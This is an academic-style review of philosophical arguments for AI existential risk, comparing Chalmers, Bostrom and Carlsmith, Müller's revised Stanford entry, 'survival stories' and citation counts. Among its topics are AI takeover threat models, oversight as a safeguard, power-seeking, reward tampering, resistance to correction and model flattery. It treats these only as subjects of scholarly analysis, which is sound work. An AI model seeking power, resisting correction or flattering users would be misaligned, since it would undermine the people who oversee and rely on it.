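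Chalmers's qualification "absent defeaters" is also less reassuring in light of the survey. A disaster big enough to end AI research permanently would probably be a global catastrophe itself. People could decide to stop, but companies and armies have strong reasons to continue. Without a body able to enforce a worldwide ban, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini expect any halt to be local and temporary. They still conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case, and they ask readers to treat all their arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible.

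### Survival stories

In the journal Philosophy of AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduced the argument still further:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

These are not Müller and Cannon's two premises. They mention neither superintelligence nor orthogonality, and their conclusion is that AI *will* destroy humanity, which almost nobody asserts outright. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the argument as a framework. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, so they ask how each could fail. They find four main ways, which they call survival stories:

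| Survival story | Why humanity survives | The main difficulty | What it suggests we should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard | Progress has been fast, and AI attracts a great deal of money and talent | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Every country must agree, although each would gain from carrying on | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
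| Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from destroying us | Resources are scarce, and we plan to control AI | Cooperate with AI so that it is content to live alongside us |
| Oversight | We detect and disable dangerous systems | The stronger the AI, the more reliable our safeguards must be | Prevent accidents and monitor systems closely |

They compare the stories to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes, where the danger is stopped if any one layer works. If each layer has an even chance of working, given that the others have failed, all four fail one time in sixteen, so the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. To get it below one in a thousand, each layer would have to work about 82 per cent of the time. This is why they say that an optimist who wants to rule out significant risk has to be unreasonably confident.

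The calculation has the same form as Carlsmith's. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that anyone can produce survival stories from a similar argument by Dung by denying its premises one at a time. Their approach makes the sceptic state a position. Soares and Lifland had complained that Carlsmith's list of things that must go wrong put the burden of proof on people worried about AI, whereas this approach puts it on people who expect things to go well. A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody needs to choose one story, since moderate confidence in each of the four adds up to a good deal of confidence in survival.

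The results are hard to compare with Carlsmith's 5 per cent because the time spans and the definitions of destruction differ. He asked about 2070, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask about the next few thousand years. Oversight looks much worse over that period. Safeguards with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing disastrously each year would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also do not count it as destruction if AI systems take political control and leave people free to run their private lives, which Carlsmith would probably call disempowerment.

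In the article's passage on technical plateaus, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Chalmers for the objection that intelligence may not be a single thing that machines can have more or less of, although he had raised that objection in order to answer it. They refer readers to Kurzweil for the singularity itself.

### The Stanford entry, six years on

Müller published a thorough revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the ethics of AI and robotics on 27 March 2026. He estimates that more has probably been written on the subject since early 2020 than in all the time before, and says that his selection therefore has to be narrower and "more prone to errors". The encyclopedia had archived its Spring 2026 edition six days earlier, so that edition should still contain the old text. The encyclopedia's *What's New* (2026) shows no further change to the entry between 11 August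 and 10 November, although a separate entry on the epistemology of AI appeared in October.

The part on catastrophic risk changed more than its length suggests:

| Topic | 2020 entry | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Singularity", the last of ten debates | "Superintelligence & Existential Risk", the eighth of ten |
| Main argument | Self-improving machines, with extinction discussed separately | A "classic narrative" in two steps |
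| Chalmers | "A common version" of the argument | The version "now used more commonly" |
| Orthogonality thesis | Paraphrased in one sentence | Quoted in full from Bostrom's 2012 paper |
| Instrumental convergence thesis | Not named | Named and explained |
| Dates that make no real difference | 30, 300 or 3000 years | 3, 30 or 3000 years |
| Whether intelligence forms a single scale | An objection to Kurzweil and Bostrom | Absent |

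In the classic narrative, AI first surpasses human intelligence, at which point its development escapes human control. After that, there is a significant probability of "massive negative consequences", including human extinction. Müller says that optimists like Kurzweil and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accept only the first step, while pessimists like Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the danger follows from it.

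This describes well who disagrees with whom, but it is a weaker argument than the one Müller and Cannon had reconstructed. Their second premise was the orthogonality thesis, which is a reason to expect danger, while the second step here is only the claim that there is danger. Müller gives reasons in the following paragraphs, where he says that the step seems to involve orthogonality and the view that AI is close to human level. But how close AI is bears on the first step, and a little later he says that the date of a catastrophe does not really matter.

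Müller also removed the explanation of why machines would far surpass us. In 2020 he had written that superintelligent systems would quickly improve themselves or develop even more intelligent ones. Now only the quotation from Good contains that reasoning. Müller describes Chalmers's version as being about an increase in intelligence to the level of superintelligence and doesn't mention machines that design better machines. The new text therefore gives Chalmers a higher standing but includes less of his argument. The wording "now used more commonly" comes from the 2019 draft. Müller toned it down before publication and has now restored it without adding any evidence about use.

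Müller's treatment of Bostrom improved a great deal. In 2020 he had called rationality and morality "entirely independent dimensions", which is not what the orthogonality thesis says. Readers can now see that Bostrom was talking about which combinations are possible "in principle". The paperclip machine used to appear only in the discussion of control, as a modern King Midas. It now shows how a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might turn dangerous because it realises that more resources would help, which is much closer to Bostrom's purpose.

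The discussion of objections is less reliable. Müller says his paper with Cannon argues that orthogonality and instrumental convergence together imply two incompatible notions of intelligence. That fits the paper's example of the Go program AlphaGo+++, but its main objection was that the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis use "intelligence" in different senses. Müller cites Dung for the opposite view and thanks him for detailed comments on the entry. He does not mention Häggström, who had defended the argument against the same paper at greater length.

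The rewritten Stanford entry is somewhat less sceptical in tone than the 2020 version. Müller no longer calls the participants "technophiles", and he now attributes religious undertones to "some discussions" instead of writing of "clear religious undertones". He once described whether the singularity is just a myth as the interesting philosophical question, but he now says that people who called it a myth tried to stop the discussion. He also observes that avoiding extinction has become a common theme in the big AI companies.

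He still concludes that the subject deserves discussion even at a very low probability, and he still sets no lower limit. But he now warns that the debate often goes with "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of an enormous long-term benefit outweighs a reliable moderate benefit. This partly makes up for the reasoning about small probabilities that he cut from the 2019 draft, because readers learn that there is a problem with multiplying very small chances by very large stakes, and where philosophers have argued about it.

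### Carlsmith at second hand

Carlsmith is still missing from both the revised entry's bibliography and its internet resources. The encyclopedia's preference for refereed work cannot explain this, because the internet resources exist partly for preprints, and Müller lists several there, including the *International AI Safety Report* and a survey of AI researchers. In any case, Oxford University Press had published Carlsmith's chapter in 2025. Müller may have thought the argument unimportant or a variant of Bostrom's, or he may have missed it, which is the kind of error he had warned readers to expect.

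Müller takes the power-seeking argument from the Philosophy Compass survey, which he cites, together with Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, as the source for the term "instrumental convergence". Both are odd choices. Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, which Müller quotes in the next paragraph for orthogonality, and Gallow's paper mostly attacks the idea. A student looking for the original statement therefore has to find it through a survey or a critic.

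A reader who opens the survey will find the four questions and, through them, Carlsmith. But nothing in the entry suggests that a detailed argument exists about who would build dangerous systems, why they would use them, and how often people might get a chance to stop. Müller's section moves from superintelligence to its possible goals and then to the problem of controlling it, without using the term "power-seeking".

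Stanford Encyclopedia authors should avoid showcasing their own work, but in this section alone Müller cites seven items that he wrote or edited. Some of these are hard to avoid, since he edited early collections on the subject and ran one of the first surveys of expert opinion. Still, the selection reflects one person's work and reading, as it did in 2020.

### From superintelligence to risk in general

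Müller writes that AI ethics probably still lacks "a well-established scope, method, or canonical works". In the same entry he refers to a classic narrative and to "classic arguments" for existential risk. These remarks are compatible because the first is about AI ethics as a whole, including privacy, bias and employment, and a single topic within the field can still have a book that everybody cites.

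He also thinks that some of the debate about long-term risk is moving away from superintelligence and back to AI risk in general. Positions on extinction "now seem hardened", he says, while there is more movement on general risk. His examples only partly support this. He lists Bostrom and Yudkowsky's 2014 handbook chapter among the hardened positions, but it is mostly about other subjects. He cites an article by Yoshua Bengio and many others as a sign of the new direction, but its title, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, suggests that they still worry about disaster.

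In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is the familiar kind, in which a superintelligence escapes control and takes over. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, any one of which a society might survive. For example, automated propaganda might make people distrust every source of news, job losses might make them desperate, and a few companies might acquire more influence than governments. A shock that the same society would once have absorbed, such as a large cyberattack, might then bring it down permanently.

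Müller cites the paper in a single clause, for the point that the risk depends on whether superintelligence arrives abruptly or incrementally. This makes her idea sound like a slow version of Bostrom's takeoff. But she distinguishes two ways the catastrophe could happen, and the accumulative kind does not require a superintelligence. Rejecting every premise in Chalmers, Bostrom and Carlsmith would not by itself answer her argument.

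Her terms have already reached teaching material. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long overview of AI dangers, divides risks to whole societies into decisive and accumulative ones. It lists the erosion of shared knowledge, concentrated power, mass unemployment, the lock-in of present values, and overdependence on machines as accumulative. The treacherous turn and self-improvement come under misalignment, and power-seeking appears in a list of dangerous capabilities next to deception and autonomous replication. Bostrom's argument depended on how these ideas connect, but the overview presents them as separate hazards, so a reader has to work out how one leads to another.

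Someone could also give priority to nearer risks without doubting the distant ones. At the same workshop as Kirk-Giannini, the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that the risks of existing systems and their incremental improvements should come before those that depend on a scientific breakthrough, because people have to understand a technology before they can make it safer at a reasonable cost. The advice was sensible in 2024, but it depends on telling the two kinds of risk apart. If METR is right that current models are already speeding up AI research, incremental improvement may lead to the systems he wanted to leave until later.

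### Newer handbooks

Müller's revised entry lists the handbooks published since his first version. One might expect three of them to cover the argument: David Gunkel's *Handbook on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Nathalie Smuha's *Cambridge Handbook on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), edited by Sven Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and John Zerilli.

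Müller cites one chapter from each. He cites Lily Frank and Michal Klincewicz's chapter in Gunkel's handbook for the remark about canonical works. The other two chapters are his own. He cites his overview of the philosophy of AI, in Smuha's volume, on whether current research is heading for a singularity. His chapter in *Contemporary Debates* is about choosing between short-term and long-term ethics, and he cites it for the point that both too much and too little caution have drawbacks. He cites none of the three for the power-seeking argument. Any of these books may contain a chapter on it that he had no reason to cite, but his sources for instrumental convergence are journal articles.

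Routledge seems to have no handbook chapter on the argument, but the evidence is thin. It is mainly that Müller's list includes no Routledge handbook of AI ethics. The one Routledge handbook in his bibliography is about human enhancement, and his chapter in it, written with Alexander Erler, discusses using AI to make people more intelligent.

Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) appears in *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*, a collection of articles that is not strictly a handbook. They set aside whether advanced AI would be good or bad and ask why people believe it will transform society at all. They cite Chalmers's 2010 paper and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but not Carlsmith, who had made the case for transformative AI before turning to the danger.

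Fisher and Severini treat Bostrom's book as an episode in the history of an idea. Bostrom had rejected Kurzweil's way of predicting the singularity and relied on surveys of experts, which put human-level AI around the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini reply that many of those experts probably already shared Kurzweil's outlook. Müller and Bostrom ran the polls, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the two had organised. Only 31 per cent of the people they asked responded. This is a fair criticism of the dates, but it does not affect Bostrom's claims about what a superintelligence would want, which Fisher and Severini do not discuss.

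*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review of objections from the popular press, likewise introduces *Superintelligence* as an influential book that explores scenarios in which AI could threaten our existence. A newcomer would not learn from either description that the book contains an argument with disputable steps.

Fisher and Severini use Chalmers more precisely. He separated the intelligence explosion from the speed explosion, and they propose adding a "competition explosion", in which people who believe superintelligent machines are coming will do almost anything to be first, and their efforts make the belief more likely to come true. This is close to Carlsmith's premise about incentives and to the survey's question about why anyone would build such systems. Fisher and Severini take the idea from a 1993 paper that the novelist and computer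 scientist Vernor Vinge wrote for NASA.

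## What citation counts show

Only a few people write encyclopedia entries and handbook chapters on AI risk, and several of them know one another. Citation counts seem to be a good independent check on which arguments became standard because they add up the choices of hundreds of writers, though the counts depend heavily on who does the counting.

In August 2026 the research portal of the Australian National University credited Chalmers's 2010 paper with 427 citations, or about 27 a year. The figure comes from SciVal, a commercial tool that uses the Scopus database, which covers most academic fields. PhilArchive, an open archive that shares its records with the philosophy index PhilPapers, gave the same article 122 citations no later than November 2025. The same list has counts for Good's paper and for Bostrom's paper and book:

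| Work | Published | Citations on PhilArchive | Citations per year to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | 308 | 28 |
| Chalmers, *The Singularity* (journal article) | 2010 | 122 | 8 |
| Chalmers, article and 2016 reprint together | 2010 | 197 | 13 |
| Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* | 2012 | 44 | 3 |
| Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* | 1965 | 55 | 1 |

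For comparison, Garrett Hardin's 1968 paper *The Tragedy of the Commons*, on the overuse of shared resources, has 943 citations on the same list, or about 17 a year. Philosophers have therefore cited *Superintelligence* more often per year than one of the best-known papers in social science.

Bostrom's book has 28 citations a year in PhilArchive, well ahead of Chalmers's work in the same database. Chalmers's figure in SciVal is 27 a year, so mixing the two databases makes the works look about equally cited. Works can be compared safely only within one database, and even then the records need checking.

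The list has no citation count for Carlsmith's report or for the 2024 survey in Philosophy Compass. Both are much newer than the other works, and citations of Carlsmith's report would be especially hard to count.

### Why the databases disagree

Databases differ in which publications they include. According to *AI safety* (2020), a quantitative overview of the field, Web of Science has relatively little on such a new subject. Google Scholar has far more, including important preprints, but the quality varies a lot. Scopus falls in between.

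Citation totals for a single author can differ enormously between sources. Rankless' *Nick Bostrom*, a profile based on the open catalogue OpenAlex, lists 47 papers by Bostrom with about 3,100 citations in mid-2026. Bostrom's *CV* gives a total of more than 31,000, without naming a database. Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper is in the index and has itself been cited, which probably explains part of the gap. We can learn little about AI risk from either total. Rankless files 22 of the 47 papers under astronomy and astrophysics, and describes Bostrom first as a scholar in that field.

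Databases also mistakenly split one work into several. PhilArchive treats Chalmers's paper as three works: the journal article, with 122 citations; the version in Awret's 2016 collection, with 75 (a duplicate of that record gives 70); and the reprint in *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, with eight. PhilArchive dates the reprint to 2009, a year before the paper came out, and one of the eight works it lists as citing the reprint is Murray Shanahan's contribution to the 2012 symposium on the journal article.

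Adding the records together may count some writers twice, since they can cite both the article and a reprint. If few writers cite both, counting the records separately understates Chalmers's influence by at least a third. The university's record is also muddled, giving the title and page numbers of the journal article but an abstract that begins "This chapter".

PhilArchive wrongly dates *Superintelligence* to 2003 and lists Bostrom as its editor. A yearly rate calculated from that date would be 14 citations, half the true figure.

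### Books, preprints and articles

Bostrom's short 2012 paper contains two of his main ideas, but authors can get both from his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, the online post that introduced Müller and Cannon's two-premise version, Cannon takes the definition of orthogonality from the book, while Müller's 2026 Stanford entry quotes it from the paper. The paper's 44 citations therefore understate how often people use its ideas. People cite the book for many reasons, so we can't tell how many of its 308 citations concern those ideas.

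Carlsmith's report has no single publication date, because it came out as a draft, a preprint and then a shortened chapter. The second arXiv version of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in August 2024, only fixed a link, added others and corrected a typo. Thorstad cites the report as 2021 and the chapter as 2025, while the Philosophy Compass survey gives 2022. A database could divide these citations among several records, as PhilArchive did with Chalmers's. The citation rate also depends on the starting date. If the report had 100 citations at the end of 2026, that would be about 18 a year counted from the draft of April 2021, but 22 a year from the preprint of June 2022.

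Survey articles receive some citations that could have gone to the works they summarise. Müller, for example, cited the survey rather than *The Superintelligent Will* for the term "instrumental convergence". A high count for a survey may therefore mean that the older argument is spreading among readers who learn it second-hand.

### Who appears in the reference works

The bibliographies and texts of the reference works show something different from the citation counts. The table covers eight works and separates quotation, paraphrase and bare mention.

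| Reference work | Chalmers | Bostrom | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky's Cambridge chapter (2014) | No citation for the singularity | Paraphrase of his definition of existential risk; book recommended | Not yet written |
| Stanford entry on AI (2018) | Paraphrase of the premises, without qualifiers | Quotation of his summary of the case for catastrophe | Not yet written |
| Stanford entry on AI ethics (2020) | Name, with one sentence on the singularity | Paraphrase of orthogonality in one sentence | Not yet written |
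| Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI (2020) | Not in the index | Title of the book, in a chapter on anthropology | Not yet written |
| Internet Encyclopedia entry (about 2021) | Name only, for the term "singularity" | Paraphrase of his view of superintelligence and the paperclip machine | Published the same year |
| Vold and Harris's Oxford chapter (2021) | Name, as a close attempt at stating the argument | Paraphrase of both theses as premises | Published the same year |
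| Philosophy Compass survey (2024) | Paraphrase of the premises, with qualifiers | Paraphrase of the power-seeking argument | Name, for particular points and his estimate |
| Stanford entry on AI ethics (2026) | Name, with one sentence on the singularity | Quotation of orthogonality; paraphrase of instrumental convergence | No citation |

Bostrom appears in all eight reference works, which fits his lead in the counts. But they don't always draw most closely on his most cited work. The fullest statement of orthogonality in any of them is Müller's 2026 quotation from Bostrom's 2012 paper, which has the fewest citations of the five entries in the first table.

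Two of the eight works set out Chalmers's premises, so in this respect he does better than his citation count suggests. None sets out Bostrom's argument in Bostrom's own order, although Vold and Harris turn Bostrom's theses into premises of their own. When authors have room for a numbered argument, they tend to reproduce Chalmers's. Otherwise they mostly just mention him in connection with the word "singularity".

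Good's paragraph is the most surprising case, because both versions of Müller's entry and the Internet Encyclopedia quote it even though the paper averages less than one citation a year on PhilArchive. The paragraph is vivid and short enough to quote in a few lines. Chalmers's argument takes longer to explain, and the one in *Superintelligence* takes several chapters.

Only the last two works could have featured Carlsmith prominently, and neither gives him much attention. Journal authors who criticise the power-seeking argument, as Thorstad does, have reason to choose Carlsmith's version because they can attack its premises separately. An encyclopedist summarising the debate in a few paragraphs has less use for six premises with a probability for each.

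PhilPapers also has categories, some of which open with a "Key works" paragraph where an editor sorts the works by their role. The one on longtermism separates "canonical articulations", other treatments and key objections, which a citation count would add together.

That paragraph includes none of the three arguments about AI. For extinction, it refers readers to Ord's 2020 book, a 2013 paper by Bostrom on why existential risk should be a priority, and a separate category on existential risk. It cites Bostrom and Thorstad only for work on other questions. This is reasonable in a list on longtermism, but Bostrom's inclusion is not support for his views on AI. The list also reflects the choices of whoever edits the category, so it has the same weakness as a handbook's table of contents.

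### Three studies of the literature

*The state of global catastrophic risk research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), is the largest relevant study. They searched OpenAlex in July 2024 for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. The number published each year grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. After discarding irrelevant and unconnected documents, they based their review on 1,105, which fell into ten clusters. AI was prominent, with climate change close behind.

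Jehn and colleagues grouped documents by the references they share, a method called bibliographic coupling, and gave less weight to popular references. If 500 documents in the collection cite *Superintelligence*, sharing that reference adds only 1/500 to the link between two papers. If only two documents cite an obscure article, sharing it adds 1/2. This weighting seems right, because two authors who cite *Superintelligence* might have almost nothing else in common.

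Three works have been named the most prominent in the literature on catastrophe, by citations and by OpenAlex's relevance score: Bostrom's 2002 paper introducing the term "existential risk", a 2008 book he edited with Milan Ćirković, and Ord's *The Precipice*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of them. Bostrom therefore leads in this wider literature as well as among philosophers.

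Jehn and colleagues describe the AI cluster without mentioning Chalmers or Carlsmith, and they single out Vold and Harris's chapter as a summary of the philosophical arguments. The omission is weak evidence about Carlsmith's influence, because they were choosing a few typical documents, not ranking them. Their collection would also leave out a paper about the singularity that used neither search phrase.

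In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh look at a different literature. They searched Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023 for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential ones added 117. They kept 383 after screening.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its data contain errors. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that tamper with their own reward or resist correction. Only some of the papers in this group discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing extinction, and that defining it by extinction may put off researchers who care about safety for other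 reasons.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's conclusion about the breadth of the field is well supported, but their search partly determined the proportions. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and machine learning, so it brought in many papers about noisy data. The search would miss a philosophy paper on orthogonality unless the paper used one of the three word stems. They included few preprints and no discussions from forums such as LessWrong, where people have argued about these ideas for years. The study therefore shows that Bostrom's kind of argument is a minor subject in peer-reviewed technical work, but not how many technical researchers accept it.

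*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the nearest thing to a study of whether researchers in AI ethics cite those in AI safety, but it measures co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller chose this measure partly because they regard citations as a noisy and imperfect sign of how people receive an idea. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one of the two groups.

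Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers', are within their own group. These numbers give the overall figure of 83.1 per cent only if one leaves out every collaboration involving somebody who works on both subjects, and such people make up 51 per cent of the authors in the network. Without those collaborations, there are about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each one between the two groups, so 4.9 out of every 5.9, or 83 per cent, are within a group.

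The remaining authors are still divided. If they chose partners at random, only about half of their collaborations would stay within a group. But the researchers who connect the two sides are less remarkable than Roytburg and Miller suggest. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Co-authorship networks in general tend to depend on a few well-connected people.

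This separation may help explain why a large handbook of AI ethics gave existential risk only three pages in 2020. The connection is loose, because the study covers computing conferences, while most of the encyclopedia and handbook authors are philosophers.

### What a citation leaves out

Recent papers often trace the whole debate to Bostrom. Roytburg and Miller write that the AI safety tradition began with philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Their bibliography contains *Superintelligence* and a talk Bostrom gave the following year, but nothing by Chalmers or Carlsmith. They cite the book for the claim that the possible outcomes of superintelligence are so extreme that alignment research has to come first. They also cite it for the view, associated with effective altruism, that reducing existential risk is a long-term moral priority. Neither claim explains why a superintelligence would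 be dangerous.

Critics use the same shorthand. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) attacks what he calls the "classic chain" of intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment, and credits it to Good and Bostrom. The intelligence explosion does come from Good's paper, although Chalmers gave the careful defence of it. Bostrom argued for all three, but the chain omits orthogonality and instrumental convergence, his reasons for expecting misalignment to be lethal.

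El Louadi's objections have this problem. He points out that current models tend to flatter their users, and calls this the opposite of the "cold instrumental convergence" in the risk scenarios. But a machine that gained by pleasing people would have an instrumental reason to flatter them, so flattery is not evidence against Bostrom's thesis. His stronger objection was that AI had shown no sign of accelerating its own development by November 2025, but METR's findings at Anthropic a year later have weakened it considerably.

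El Louadi also lists "autonomous strategic awareness" among the things that have not happened. "Strategic awareness" is one of the three properties in Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system, but El Louadi attributes the argument to Good and Bostrom. He may have picked up the phrase indirectly or arrived at it himself. If it did come from Carlsmith, a citation count would miss that influence, as it would whenever someone absorbs an idea without knowing its source.

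A citation can also come from a work that rejects the argument or has little to do with it. PhilArchive's record of the 2016 reprint of Chalmers's paper shows four of the works that cite it. One is Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which rejects the argument. Another is Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism*, which is unlikely to assess Chalmers's premises. Each adds one to his total, just as a paper defending the argument would.

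Even sympathetic citations may change a claim. Bostrom wrote that the convergent subgoals are useful for "a wide range of final goals". In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Richard Ngo and Adam Bales attribute to him the stronger claim that these subgoals are useful for "almost any final goal". They also leave out his inference that many agents will probably pursue them.
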